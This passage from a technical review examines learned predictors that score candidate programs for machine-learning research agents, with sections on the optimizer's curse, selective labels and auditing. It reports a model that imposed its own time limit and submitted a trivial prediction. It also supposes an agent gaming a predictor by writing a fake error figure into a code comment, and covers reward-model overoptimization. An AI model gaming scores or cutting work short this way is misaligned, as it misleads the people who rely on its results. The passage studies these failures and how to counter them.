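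This gap is probably smaller for a predictor that reads finished code, because the code settles many choices that a proposal leaves open. Bansal and colleagues' test with two implementers supports this. When an idea specified exact settings, Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 produced the same result, and 25 of 66 ideas led to identical scores. The large differences came from a few ideas that left choices open, such as which extra data to use, or from faulty implementations. In some of the faulty implementations, the model added its own time limit, stopped training early and submitted a trivial prediction. An agent that ranks ideas before writing code can misjudge them for either reason, and it can avoid some of these errors by judging the code instead.

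### New programs and new tasks

Trained predictors do best on programs close to their training data. ForeCritic was right on about 81.5% of test pairs when both programs had appeared in training, 77.7% when one was new and 71.5% when both were. These percentages are derived from the accuracies Lee and colleagues report for all test pairs, pairs with at least one new program, and pairs with two.

Lee and colleagues argue that the pairs with two new programs are simply harder, because the accuracy of Kev-9B, which had trained on none of the programs, also fell on them, from 54.5% to 48.1%. Harder pairs should move a weak judge's accuracy towards 50% but not below it, so at least part of that fall is probably chance. Familiarity with individual programs may therefore explain more of ForeCritic's decline than they suggest. ForeCritic still beat Kev-9B by more than 23 points on these pairs, so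 training helped even on new programs.

All those pairs came from tasks in ForeCritic's training data. On the 91 pairs of fresh programs, ForeCritic judged 70.3% correctly, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash without reasoning judged 63.7% correctly. Nine of the ten tasks in this set were new to ForeCritic. With so few pairs, the difference could be chance, so a team with a new task can't count on the large lead over general models that ForeCritic showed on familiar tasks.

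MLE-World correctly predicted 77.9% of terminal outputs on familiar tasks but only 53.3% on new ones. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which had trained on none of these runs, scored 41.1% on the familiar tasks and 42.1% on the new ones, so the new tasks were not harder in general. MLE-World's lead over it shrank from about 37 points to 11. MLE-World's predicted scores would probably lose even more accuracy on a new task, because they depend heavily on information about the task's usual range of scores.

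The 77.9% figure may also be too high for unusual programs on familiar tasks. Ko and colleagues removed near-copies from the test, but many test programs still closely resembled training programs. For 48% of the repairs, the most similar training program was the faulty program that the agent was repairing. MLE-World has much less relevant training data when an agent tries an approach absent from the logs, but such an approach may be necessary to improve results when a search has stalled.

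### The order of the two programs

On 22 of the 91 fresh pairs, ForeCritic chose a different program when the two programs swapped places in the prompt, so it was right in only one of the two orders. Of the other 69 pairs, it was right in both orders on 53 and wrong in both on 16.

When ForeCritic's two answers agreed, they were right on 77% of pairs. Disagreement between the answers is thus a useful sign that the prediction is unreliable, and an agent could then run both programs. But agreement alone doesn't show that a model predicts well. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash kept its choice more often than ForeCritic, but was right on only about two thirds of the pairs where it did so.

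Another option is to average the probabilities from the two orders. Lee and colleagues prove that, if the order is unrelated to which program is better, the average has a log loss no higher than the mean loss of the two separate predictions. Suppose ForeCritic gives the better program a probability of 0.8 in one order and 0.4 in the other. The separate losses are 0.22 and 0.92, which average 0.57, while the averaged probability of 0.6 has a loss of 0.51. The proof doesn't cover accuracy, and averaging slightly lowered ForeCritic's accuracy on the 91 pairs, to 69.2%.

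A predictor's choice between two programs may depend on which one it sees first. A test that shows each pair only once cannot detect this, even if the better program comes first exactly half the time. In use, a search with this problem would keep a different program when the same batch arrives in another order.

### Simple programs against elaborate ones

Some evidence suggests that language models do not generally favour elaborate programs. In the question-rating task, DeepSeek-V3.2 preferred decision trees to a deep network. Zheng and colleagues describe another case, from a task on finding salt deposits in seismic images. It compared a program using a vision transformer, a large network already trained on millions of everyday photographs, with one using a standard U-Net, an older design that labels every pixel of an image.

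The seismic images are 101 by 101 pixels, but the transformer needs 224 by 224. The model's reasoning was that enlarging the images would blur the salt's fine boundaries, and it correctly chose the U-Net. Zheng and colleagues also found that the model beat the rule of picking the more complex program even when the two were about equally complex.

The two cases are only examples the researchers selected. Across all 880 pairs from the salt task, DeepSeek-V3.2 was right 54.3% of the time. Newer models can also underestimate a simple change, as Opus 5.5 did with the stronger regularization for the dog-breed classifier. GPT-6 Astra proposed that change but also expected it to lower the score. However, a simpler classifier makes sense when there are 2,048 overlapping inputs and few labelled photographs per breed.

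## How the search itself creates errors

A test on a fixed set of program pairs measures how often a predictor is wrong about programs selected independently of its predictions. In a search, the predictions determine which programs the agent keeps, runs and revises, and this creates further errors that the test cannot detect.

### The best prediction is usually too good

Suppose the true errors of ten bike programs average 0.45, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The predictor's estimates are right on average, but each is off by a random amount with the same standard deviation. The program with the lowest predicted error is probably one whose error the predictor underestimates. On average, its predicted error is 0.406 and its true error is 0.428. If the best program so far has an error of 0.42, the new program will look like a clear improvement even though it is, on average, slightly worse.

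James Smith and Robert Winkler described this effect in 2006 and called it the *optimizer's curse*. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. Let A be the option with the highest estimate and B the option that is truly best. A's estimate is at least as high as B's, and A's true value is at most B's. A's estimate therefore exceeds its true value by at least as much as B's does. Because the estimates are right on average, this excess averages zero for B, so its average for A cannot be negative.

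If all the options are equally good, the average excess is 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error with three options and 1.54 with ten, the same numbers as in the screening formula. The excess is smaller when the options differ, but not by as much as the 2006 paper stated. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) replaced some of that paper's figures because of an error in the simulation. With three options spaced one standard deviation apart, a decision maker picks the best one 73% of the time, but the average excess is still 0.54 standard deviations, not the 0.22 originally reported. Errors that all candidates share do less harm, because they don't affect the choice. Revisions of one program share most of their code, so the effect within a batch is probably smaller than in the bike example.

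The remedy is to shrink each prediction towards the average. If true scores and prediction errors are independent and normally distributed, the expected true score is

average + (prediction − average) × V / (V + E)

where V is the variance of the true scores and E the variance of the prediction errors. In the bike example the factor is 1/2, which turns 0.406 into 0.428. If all candidates get the same factor, their order stays the same, so shrinking helps only when the agent compares a prediction with a measured score. The order can change when some predictions are more reliable than others. Suppose the predictor gives a familiar kind of program an error of 0.43, with a standard deviation of 0.01, and an unusual one 0.42, with a standard deviation of 0.03. After shrinking, the estimates are 0.434 and 0.441, so the familiar program is the better bet. An exploration bonus pushes the other way,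 because it accepts a worse bet in order to learn something.

Shrinking requires knowing the average and spread of true scores on the task, which Ben-Haim identifies as the main difficulty. An agent can learn them only from real runs, and it has few of those early in a search. If the agent shrinks too much, an excellent program may never look like a new best, so the agent may never run it.

Researchers have measured a form of this effect in AIDE, an agent that runs every candidate program. Its validation scores kept rising after its test results had levelled off. The closest evidence for predictions comes from the study by Bansal and colleagues, where the gains predicted by language models were too large on average. Any estimate of how much this effect harms a complete search guided by predictions is still an inference from the theory.

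### Rejected programs leave no record

A bank that turns down a loan applicant never learns whether that person would have repaid. This is the *selective-labels problem*, which D'Amour (2025) describes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* as having evaluation data "collected under the very decision system we seek to improve".

Agents with predictors have the same problem. ForeAgent runs one candidate in ten, and the gated best-of-N agent with MLE-World ran about 24 of 460. Suppose an agent screens 1,000 bike programs, runs the 200 with the best predictions and finds that 180 of them beat its starting program. The log shows a 90% success rate, and it would look the same whether 300 of the 800 rejected programs would also have beaten the starting program or none would have.

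Retraining the predictor on this log can preserve its mistakes, and overly pessimistic predictions tend to last longer than overly optimistic ones. If the predictor overrates neural networks, the agent runs some, and their poor scores are evidence against the mistake. If it underrates them, the agent runs only decision trees, so the log will contain no neural network results that could correct the predictor, however many more programs the agent runs.

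ForeCritic and MLE-World have largely avoided this problem so far, because their training data come from agents that ran their candidates without a predictor. As a next step, Lee and colleagues propose a predictor that keeps learning from its own agent's runs, which would expose it to the problem. The closest measurement in machine-learning agents comes from Ko and colleagues, who report that a world model trained only on clean runs is least accurate on buggy programs, but this is a different kind of selection. The rest of the argument is an inference from fields such as criminal justice and lending.

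The remedy is to run a random sample of the rejected candidates. Running 5% of the 800 rejected programs adds 40 runs to the original 200, or 20% more. If 15 of the 40 beat the starting program, the agent has wrongly rejected about 300 programs, with a standard error of about 60. In later training, each of the 40 should count 20 times, because it represents 20 rejected programs. Running only the programs that were narrowly rejected would take fewer runs but would miss those the predictor wrongly rejected with high confidence. With random sampling, however, most of the added runs will probably go to poor programs.

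### One wrong choice, followed through the tree

A wrong prediction can also misdirect later steps, because the agent revises the program it kept. Suppose AIDE uses ForeCritic in place of runs, and its best bike program has a true error of 0.44. The agent then writes four revisions, one after another:

| Step | Revision | ForeCritic's decision | True error of the kept program | True error without the first mistake |
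|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use demand in neighbouring hours as an input | Keep (wrong) | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| 2 | Add the average demand for each hour of the week | Keep (right) | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| 3 | Train on the logarithm of the counts | Keep (right) | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| 4 | Remove the neighbouring hours | Reject (wrong) | 0.45 | 0.41 |

In steps 2 and 3 the agent makes good changes to the wrong program. Removing the neighbouring hours in step 4 would correct the error, but a predictor that overrates them in step 1 will probably also predict that removing them makes the program worse. The two mistakes have the same cause, so a calculation that treats errors as independent would underestimate the risk.

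Running the program after step 1 would have exposed the problem, provided the agent set aside whole days for validation. If it had set aside random rows instead, using the neighbouring hours would have improved the validation score too. ForeAgent would have run the first revision immediately, measured 0.48 and returned to the program that scored 0.44. MLE-World's agent would have done the same, because it always runs a program that is predicted to be the new best. ML-Master with ForeCritic would have searched the wrong branch more because of the high prediction. It would still have made some visits to other branches because of its exploration term, but the same predictor would have judged the programs there.

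Without runs to correct it, a predictor must be fairly accurate just to keep the search from going backwards. Suppose 30.4% of revisions are improvements, as they were for plain AIDE, good and bad changes are equally large, and the predictor is equally accurate on both. Out of 100 revisions, the agent would then keep the following numbers:

| Predictor | Good revisions kept | Bad revisions kept | Net |
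|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, 56.0% accurate | 17 | 31 | −14 |
| ForeCritic on fresh programs, 70.3% accurate | 21 | 21 | +1 |
| The same, but replacing a program only at 70% confidence or more | 12 | 7 | +5 |
| ForeCritic on familiar tasks, 79.4% accurate | 24 | 14 | +10 |

The break-even accuracy is 69.6%. In practice the decline would slow, because a worse program is easier to improve. Still, the table is consistent with AIDE's scores, which were lower with Jev and nearly unchanged with ForeCritic. The searches with ForeCritic averaged only about 15 comparisons each, so they are weak evidence about searches with hundreds of unchecked steps.

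One remedy is to require more confidence before replacing a program, but the agent would then keep only 12 of about 30 good revisions instead of 21. Another is to check the real score by running the current best program every ten steps, which takes ten runs per 100 revisions. If the score has worsened since the previous check, the agent returns to the program it measured then and loses up to ten steps of work, including any good changes.

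### Optimizing against a reward model

In all these examples, the language model that writes the programs stays the same. Training it on predicted scores is riskier, because it learns to write whatever the predictor rates highly. If a bike predictor relies on comments in the code, the agent might learn to add a comment reporting an error of 0.38, which would improve the predicted score without improving the program.

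Researchers first measured this kind of failure in detail with chatbots. Developers often train a chatbot with a reward model, which estimates how much people would like an answer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of people, so they could compute the true score of every answer. They trained smaller proxy models on the gold model's labels and optimized a language model against each proxy. As optimization continued, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score peaked and then fell.

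In one version, the language model wrote n answers and kept the one with the highest proxy score. The gold score then followed

gold score = d(α − βd), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Here d measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the model normally writes, and α and β depend on the proxy. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score is 0.90 for 10 answers, peaks at 1.25 for about 1,400 and drops to 1.16 for 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it successfully at 60,000.

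They distinguish two causes of error. The first is selecting on noise, as in the optimizer's curse, which makes the true gain smaller than the predicted one but cannot make the true score fall if the noise is normally distributed. The second, to which they mainly attribute the fall, is that the proxy is a poor guide to answers unlike those in its training data. If the same holds for programs, choosing once among ten ordinary candidates should mostly just reduce the possible gain, while long training against a predictor could make an agent worse.

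A later result describes how the amount of training data limits the gain. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove that in a simplified model the achievable true gain grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the amount of optimization, measured as d² is above. Optimizing beyond about ln M therefore brings no further gain and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. By this formula, raising the number of comparisons from 5,000 to 500,000 would increase the achievable gain by only about 24%.

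Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The formula fitted well. For the smallest proxy, growth proportional to ln M fitted about equally well, but growth proportional to M or √M did not. The researchers selected or reweighted existing answers and did not train a language model against the proxies.

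Good results on a fixed test may not carry over to training. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes reward models that reason before they judge. On validation tasks, these models consistently beat those that answer directly, but the advantage shrank, and often reversed, when developers optimized a language model against them.

### WMRL: training research agents on predicted scores

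WMRL, short for World Model RL, is a direct test of such training with machine-learning agents. Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind DSWorld, published it in August 2026. They trained agents based on Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B on 45 Kaggle competitions:

1. The agent makes eight attempts at a task, each ending in a solution.
2. A copy of the original model, which training never changes, reads the task and each solution and predicts the outcome of a run.
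3. For about 10% of these groups of eight, called anchor groups, the system also runs the solutions and records their real scores.
4. WMRL corrects the predicted scores. Training then makes solutions that score above their group's average more likely and the others less likely.

The first correction, Online Debiasing, uses the anchor groups to learn which real score usually goes with each predicted score. It starts after 200 pairs of predicted and real scores and updates after every 64 new pairs. Suppose three solutions have predicted scores of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, and such solutions usually score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8 in real runs. The second solution's predicted score is above the group average of 0.73, so training on the raw predictions would encourage it. After the correction, its score is below the group average of 0.37, so training discourages it.

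The second correction, Inverse-Variance Denoising, gives the anchor groups more weight when predictions and real scores disagree more. An anchor group counts twice as much as a predicted group at the end of a warm-up phase, and up to four times as much later.

Yang and colleagues tested the agents on 14 new MLE-Dojo competitions and 60 tasks from DSBench, a data-science benchmark. The scores are average percentiles on the human leaderboards.

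| Source of training scores | 4B: GPU-hours | 4B: MLE-Dojo | 4B: DSBench | 9B: GPU-hours | 9B: MLE-Dojo | 9B: DSBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 7.3 | 17.1 | – | 9.6 | 23.9 |
| Real runs only | 883 | 15.2 | 25.7 | 1,174 | 18.8 | 31.2 |
| Predictions only | 269 | 12.9 | 23.1 | 330 | 16.1 | 28.0 |
| Both, uncorrected | – | 13.5 | 25.3 | – | 16.8 | 29.5 |
| Both, corrected | 286 | 16.4 | 28.8 | 349 | 21.6 | 32.8 |

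On MLE-Dojo, agents trained only on predictions improved about 70% as much as agents trained on real runs. Their final scores don't show whether they peaked earlier and then declined. Training also penalized them for moving far from the original model, which may have limited the damage. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, such a penalty had much the same effect as stopping training earlier.

Anchoring to real scores added only 17 to 19 GPU-hours. With both corrections, it raised the MLE-Dojo results by 3.5 and 5.5 points over predictions alone. Most of this gain came from the corrections, since mixing in the real scores without them added less than a point. Debiasing alone improved on the uncorrected mixture by 2.2 to 2.8 points across the two benchmarks, and denoising alone by 0.9 to 1.7.

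The corrected agents also beat those trained only on real runs by 1.2 to 3.1 points, with less than a third of the computation. The paper's theory does not explain this, because it treats a predicted score as a real score with added error, so a group with real scores should be at least as useful as one with predictions. The paper averages results over eight attempts per task but gives no margins of error for repeated training, so the lead may be partly chance. The evidence that anchored predictions can roughly match real runs is stronger than the evidence that they are better.

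The debiasing also never reverses the predicted order of two solutions, a limit that matters for exploitation. If a network with a real score of 0.3 is predicted to score 0.8, and a tree model with a real score of 0.5 is predicted to score 0.6, the network's corrected score will still be at least as high as the tree model's. The proof that the bias disappears over time assumes that the bias depends only on the real score, so it doesn't cover a predictor that overrates one kind of program.

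With one anchor group among eight and a maximum weight of four, real scores make up at most 4/11, or 36%, of the total weight in WMRL. An agent that has learned to exploit the predictor would therefore still get most of its training signal from predictions. This weakens Yang and colleagues' argument that the extra weight on anchor groups brings WMRL close to ordinary training on real runs when predictions become unreliable.

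### Refreshing the predictor

WMRL updates the correction but never the predictor. A predictor that has started to favour the wrong kind of program needs new training on the programs the agent now writes. Gao and colleagues estimated, but did not test, the benefit of training a fresh reward model in each of k rounds. Under their formula and some simplifying assumptions, the final true score rises by an amount proportional to ln k, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four. In this analysis, retraining counters the shift towards unfamiliar outputs but not selection on noise.

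Retraining ForeCritic at the original scale would take about 33 GPU-hours each time, plus the real runs that supply the labels. Those runs need to include some programs that the old predictor rejected, or the new one will not learn which rejections were wrong.

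## Testing a predictor before and during use

A team can first test a predictor on stored programs with known scores, then run candidates that the predictor rejects during a live search, and finally compare complete searches with and without it. Each stage takes more compute than the one before. The first stage needs no new runs, and a weak predictor should already fail there.

### Choosing the reference score

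Evaluators check a prediction against a reference score, which on a benchmark should be the test score. A company with its own data has no hidden test set, so it has to make one by setting aside labelled rows that neither the agent nor the predictor uses before the final grading. In the bike task, the agent could train on days 1 to 13 of each month and compute validation scores on days 14 to 16, while the team holds out days 17 to 19.

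All programs should be scored on the same data split. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026), a study of machine-learning agents, measures the gap between the submission an agent picks by validation score and the best one it produced. The gap was a problem mainly for strategies whose attempts share little information. The paper suggests, but doesn't test, that the gap grows with the number of different validation methods among the programs, not with the number of submissions. It examines a fixed hidden split, like the one in AIRA2, as one remedy.

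For some pairs of programs, the winner changes from run to run. To estimate how often this happens, the team can rerun a sample of pairs with new random seeds. If the better program wins with probability q, two runs agree on the winner with probability q² + (1 − q)². If all pairs are equally noisy, agreement on 82% of them would mean that q is 0.9. Even a predictor that always picked the better program would then match the winner of a single run only 90% of the time.

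### Splitting the stored programs

| Split | Kept out of training | What good accuracy is evidence for |
|---|---|---|
| By pair | The pair itself, though both programs may appear in other training pairs | Ranking programs the predictor already knows |
| By program | Every pair that contains a held-out program | Judging new programs for a known task |
| By task | Every program for the task | Judging programs for a new task |

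Splitting the data by pair makes the test too easy, because programs seen in training can reappear in the test pairs, while an agent in a live search always has a new program to judge. Lee and colleagues tested ForeCritic mainly with this kind of split. Only 501 of their 12,438 final test pairs had two programs that were absent from training, and ForeCritic's accuracy on those pairs was eight points lower.

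Splitting by program removes many pairs from training. Suppose a task has 50 programs, which form 1,225 pairs, and the team holds out ten programs. That leaves 780 pairs for training and 45 for testing. The other 400 pairs mix a training program with a held-out one, so they can't go into training.

Holding out single programs may not be enough, because an agent's revision copies most of its parent. Ko and colleagues replaced all variable names with placeholders and excluded from the test any program whose code overlapped by an estimated 90% or more with another program for the task. Many test programs still had their parent in the training data. Holding out whole searches keeps parents and their revisions from being split between training and test data.

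A split by task needs many test tasks because accuracy can vary widely between tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 11 points across the 22 tasks for which Zheng and colleagues had at least 100 pairs. If another predictor varies as much, its average accuracy has a standard error of about 6.5 points over three new tasks and about 3.6 over ten. Foster and colleagues separated their tasks more strictly than most, developing their predictor on image, video and audio tasks and testing the complete agent only on text and tabular ones.

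### Reporting accuracy and calibration

Pooled accuracy gives most weight to the tasks with the most pairs. If a predictor is right on 85% of 900 pairs from one task and 55% of 100 pairs from another, its pooled accuracy is 82%, but the average of the two tasks is 70%. ForeCritic's accuracy is 79.4% pooled and 72.7% with tasks weighted equally. Someone with a single task should expect accuracy closer to the lower figure. Equal weighting also has a drawback, because two of the 26 tasks have only three pairs each but count as much as the others. The team should therefore set a minimum number of programs per task.

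The margin of error should also be calculated across tasks rather than pairs, because pairs that share a program are not independent. Lee and colleagues repeatedly drew whole tasks at random, with replacement, and recalculated the result each time. ForeCritic's 18.1-point gain over its starting model remained statistically significant under this method.

Accuracy on close pairs is worth reporting separately. The team can sort pairs by the gap between the two programs' test scores, measured in σ, the standard deviation of scores on the task. In the Gaussian model, a predictor with 79.4% accuracy overall is right on 97% of pairs that are 2σ apart and 83% of those 1σ apart, but only 59% of those 0.25σ apart. An agent that changes one thing at a time produces many close pairs. Zheng et al. and Foster et al. both dropped the closest pairs from their tests, which raises the reported accuracy a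 little.

To measure calibration, the team groups the predictions by stated confidence and compares each group's average confidence with the share that were right. If 50 choices have an average confidence of 0.80 and 35 are right, the gap is 0.10. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size. ForeCritic's was 0.016 on the final test and about 0.037 on fresh programs. Kev-9B's was 0.025 after rescaling, though its choices were still close to chance, so a low calibration error means little unless the accuracy is also reported. Any rescaling or confidence threshold needs to be set on data separate from the test data.

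### Regret

Accuracy treats all mistakes alike, whereas *regret* measures how much each one costs:

regret = expected score of the best candidate − expected score of the candidate chosen

In Lee and colleagues' example, one program always scores 0.60 and another wins 51% of the time but averages only 0.31. Picking the second program has a regret of 0.60 − 0.31 = 0.29, while picking the first has a regret of zero, even though that choice is right only 49% of the time.

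Measuring regret means running every candidate in some batches:

1. Let the predictor choose one candidate and record the choice.
2. Run all the candidates, each with at least two random seeds. Give a broken program the score that a failed submission would get.
3. Use one seed to identify the best candidate and the other to measure its score. With the same run for both, luck would make the best candidate look too good. The separate seed slightly understates the regret, because the program that looked best may not be.
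4. Subtract the score of the chosen candidate, divide by σ for the task, and average over batches.

Suppose four bike programs have errors of 0.43, 0.44, 0.45 and 0.46, and the predictor chooses the one with 0.44. The regret is 0.01, while a random pick would have an average regret of 0.015, so the predictor avoids a third of that. For batches of ten, the Gaussian model gives an average regret of 0.31σ at 79.4% accuracy and 1.00σ at 61.5%.

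Measuring the advantage of real validation scores over predicted ones takes many runs. Ko and colleagues used 612 runs in their test with four candidates per choice, and the 95% interval for that advantage still included zero, ranging from −0.24 to 8.01 percentile points.

A related measure is how far the chosen candidate's score is above its batch's average. Foster and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between this advantage and the agent's final score. This is some evidence that better individual choices lead to better searches, though an easy task could raise both numbers.

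### Baselines to beat

A predictor is worth its cost only if it beats simpler methods:

- *A complexity rule*, which picks the more elaborate program.
- *The nearest past program*, which gives each candidate the score of the most similar program already run.
- *The task's usual score*, which ignores the code.
- *A random gate*, which skips as many runs as the confidence gate but chooses them by chance.
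- *Fewer candidates*, all of them run, for the same total cost.

A task's usual score is the same for every program, so it can't rank two programs for that task. A better baseline for a selector is the average past score of each kind of program, such as decision trees or neural networks. If ForeCritic did no better than these averages, a 9-billion-parameter model would be unnecessary. Lee and colleagues compared ForeCritic with other models and with validation scores, but not with either baseline.

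*TasteVal* (2026) tests how well models predict an experiment's validation score from its description and the results of earlier experiments in the same run. It places their error on a scale. The bottom is the error from repeating the last score, and the top is the error that no predictor can remove, partly because two correct implementations of one description can score differently. Models have closed about half of the gap between the two.

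The equal-time baseline depends on how long a run takes. Suppose an agent takes a minute to write and judge each candidate, and it screens ten and runs one. If a run takes three minutes, each step takes 13 minutes. Without the predictor, the agent could write and run three candidates in 12 minutes and gain as much as it would by screening ten with a 61.5%-accurate predictor, so that predictor adds nothing. If a run takes an hour, each step takes 70 minutes, and without the predictor the agent could write and run only one candidate in that time.

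### Auditing rejected candidates

Before relying on a predictor, an agent can use it to evaluate every candidate while still running them all. This tests the predictor on the agent's own programs without requiring extra runs. Once the agent starts skipping runs, the team needs to audit the rejected candidates.

The simplest audit runs each rejected candidate with the same small probability. The team then compares each audited candidate's score with that of the candidate the agent kept, using the same fixed data split. If 8 of 100 audited candidates beat the one kept, the estimated false-rejection rate is 8%. The standard error is √(0.08 × 0.92 / 100), or 2.7 percentage points, so the 95% margin of error is about 5 points. The Wilson interval, which suits small rates better, runs from 4% to 15%. Even if none of the 100 had beaten the kept candidate, the true rate could be as high as 3%.

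Whether 8% is good depends on the alternative. With ten candidates per batch, the Gaussian model gives a rate of about 12% for a predictor with 79.4% accuracy, 33% for one with 61.5%, and 50% for a random pick. If noise reverses the result of 5% of comparisons between real runs, an audit would still find a rate of about 5% for a perfect predictor.

The rate per candidate also doesn't show how many batches had a better candidate rejected. If 8% of rejected candidates are better than the one chosen, a batch with nine rejections contains 0.72 better candidates on average. These could be spread over as many as 72% of the batches or concentrated in as few as 8%. Running every candidate in one of every 50 batches shows how they are distributed and also measures regret. This adds nine runs to the usual 50, an increase of 18%.

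Suppose an agent writes 1,000 candidate programs, runs 100 and rejects the other 900, and each run takes an hour. The next table shows how much computing time an audit takes.

| Rejected candidates audited | Audit runs | Hours still saved | Margin around a rate of 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 855 | ± 7.9 points |
| 11% | 100 | 800 | ± 5.3 points |
| 25% | 225 | 675 | ± 3.5 points |
| 50% | 450 | 450 | ± 2.5 points |

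Increasing the audit from 100 runs to 450 takes 350 more hours and only halves the margin of error. For most purposes, about 100 runs are enough to tell a good predictor from a poor one.

The margin of error depends on the number of audit runs, not on the share of skipped candidates audited, so a team with many searches can audit a small share in each and pool the results. In a single search, even a small share can add many runs. Auditing 5% of the candidates that the gated best-of-N agent with MLE-World skipped in eight hours would add 22 runs to its 24, although many of those programs would crash within seconds. Pooling can also hide poor predictions on one task, so a new task should start with a larger share.

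### When to go back to running everything

The team should write down its limits before the search starts, or it will be tempted to explain away a bad audit. Reasonable grounds for returning to full execution are:

- Ten or more of the first 30 audited candidates beat the one kept. At a true rate of 12% this would happen about once in 500 audits, and at a rate of one in three more than half the time.
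- Predictions above the confidence threshold are right much less often than their stated confidence.
- A real run shows that the current best program is worse than the one at the last check.
- The data, the software, the hardware or the language model that writes the code has changed. Earlier test results may then no longer apply.
- Runs have become so short that the equal-cost baseline wins.

While the agent runs every candidate program, the predictor can keep making predictions that don't affect the search. Each run then adds a test case that the predictor did not help select. The agent can start skipping runs again once the predictor meets the limits on these new programs.

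### Comparing whole agents

A predictor can choose well on single batches without improving the final submission, so the last test compares complete searches with and without it. Both agents need the same language model, hardware and total budget, and the budget has to include the time the predictor uses. Foster and colleagues' main result leaves out the 0.66 hours per 24-hour search that their predictor spent reasoning. Counting that time lowered the agent's score from 0.711 to 0.708. Lee and colleagues count every call to ForeCritic but not its loading time. Ko and colleagues report hours of real runs, which leave out the time MLE-World takes to predict, so a reader also needs the total computing time.

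A useful control is an agent that writes the same number of candidates but picks one at random. If it does as well as the guided agent, the predictor's choices added nothing.

Several searches per task are essential. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ at the usual 5% significance level, each agent needs about

n = 15.7 × s² / δ²

seeds, where s is the standard deviation of the final result between seeds. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, calculates 16 seeds for a 5-point gain, 44 for 3 points and 99 for 2 points, which implies an s of about 5 points. It warns against using the spread within one evaluation for s, because that answers a different question.

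Ko and colleagues' 12-hour searches varied by a similar amount. The standard errors of their six agents without a confidence gate imply a standard deviation between seeds of about 6 points for the average over 17 tasks. Detecting a 5-point gain would take about 25 seeds, or 5,100 hours of searching, per agent. With three seeds, they could reliably detect only differences of about 14 points or more. Comparing the agents task by task can reduce these numbers, because differences in difficulty between tasks then cancel out.

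Running more seeds does not make up for testing on too few tasks. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) compares two small networks that learn to act in a grid world. With 64 test maps, the differences between maps alone would have left one network's success rate uncertain by more than five points, no matter how many seeds the researchers added. The tasks given to a machine-learning agent correspond to these maps.

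Even a large comparison may find only a narrow advantage. Foster and colleagues ran 200 searches per agent, using 4,800 GPU-hours for each agent. A randomly chosen guided search had a 59% chance of beating a randomly chosen unguided one on the same task, both with and without pilot runs. The 95% intervals began at 50.2% with pilot runs and 50.7% without them, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Fifteen searches are too few to settle a difference of this size.

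Researchers should report results for every task on a common scale, with the share of valid submissions in a separate column. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether a gain came from better programs, fewer failures or one unusual leaderboard.

The team should compare the two agents by their hidden test scores, which neither agent may use during the search. A predictor that learned from a task's test scores has an unfair advantage on that task, so the team should use tasks outside the predictor's training data. For each agent, the team should report the test score of the submitted program and the best test score among all the programs the agent ran. If the guided agent found better programs but didn't submit them, the problem is the final choice, not the screening. Foster and colleagues also tried using their predictor to make that final choice and found no significant improvement over validation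 scores from a fixed split.
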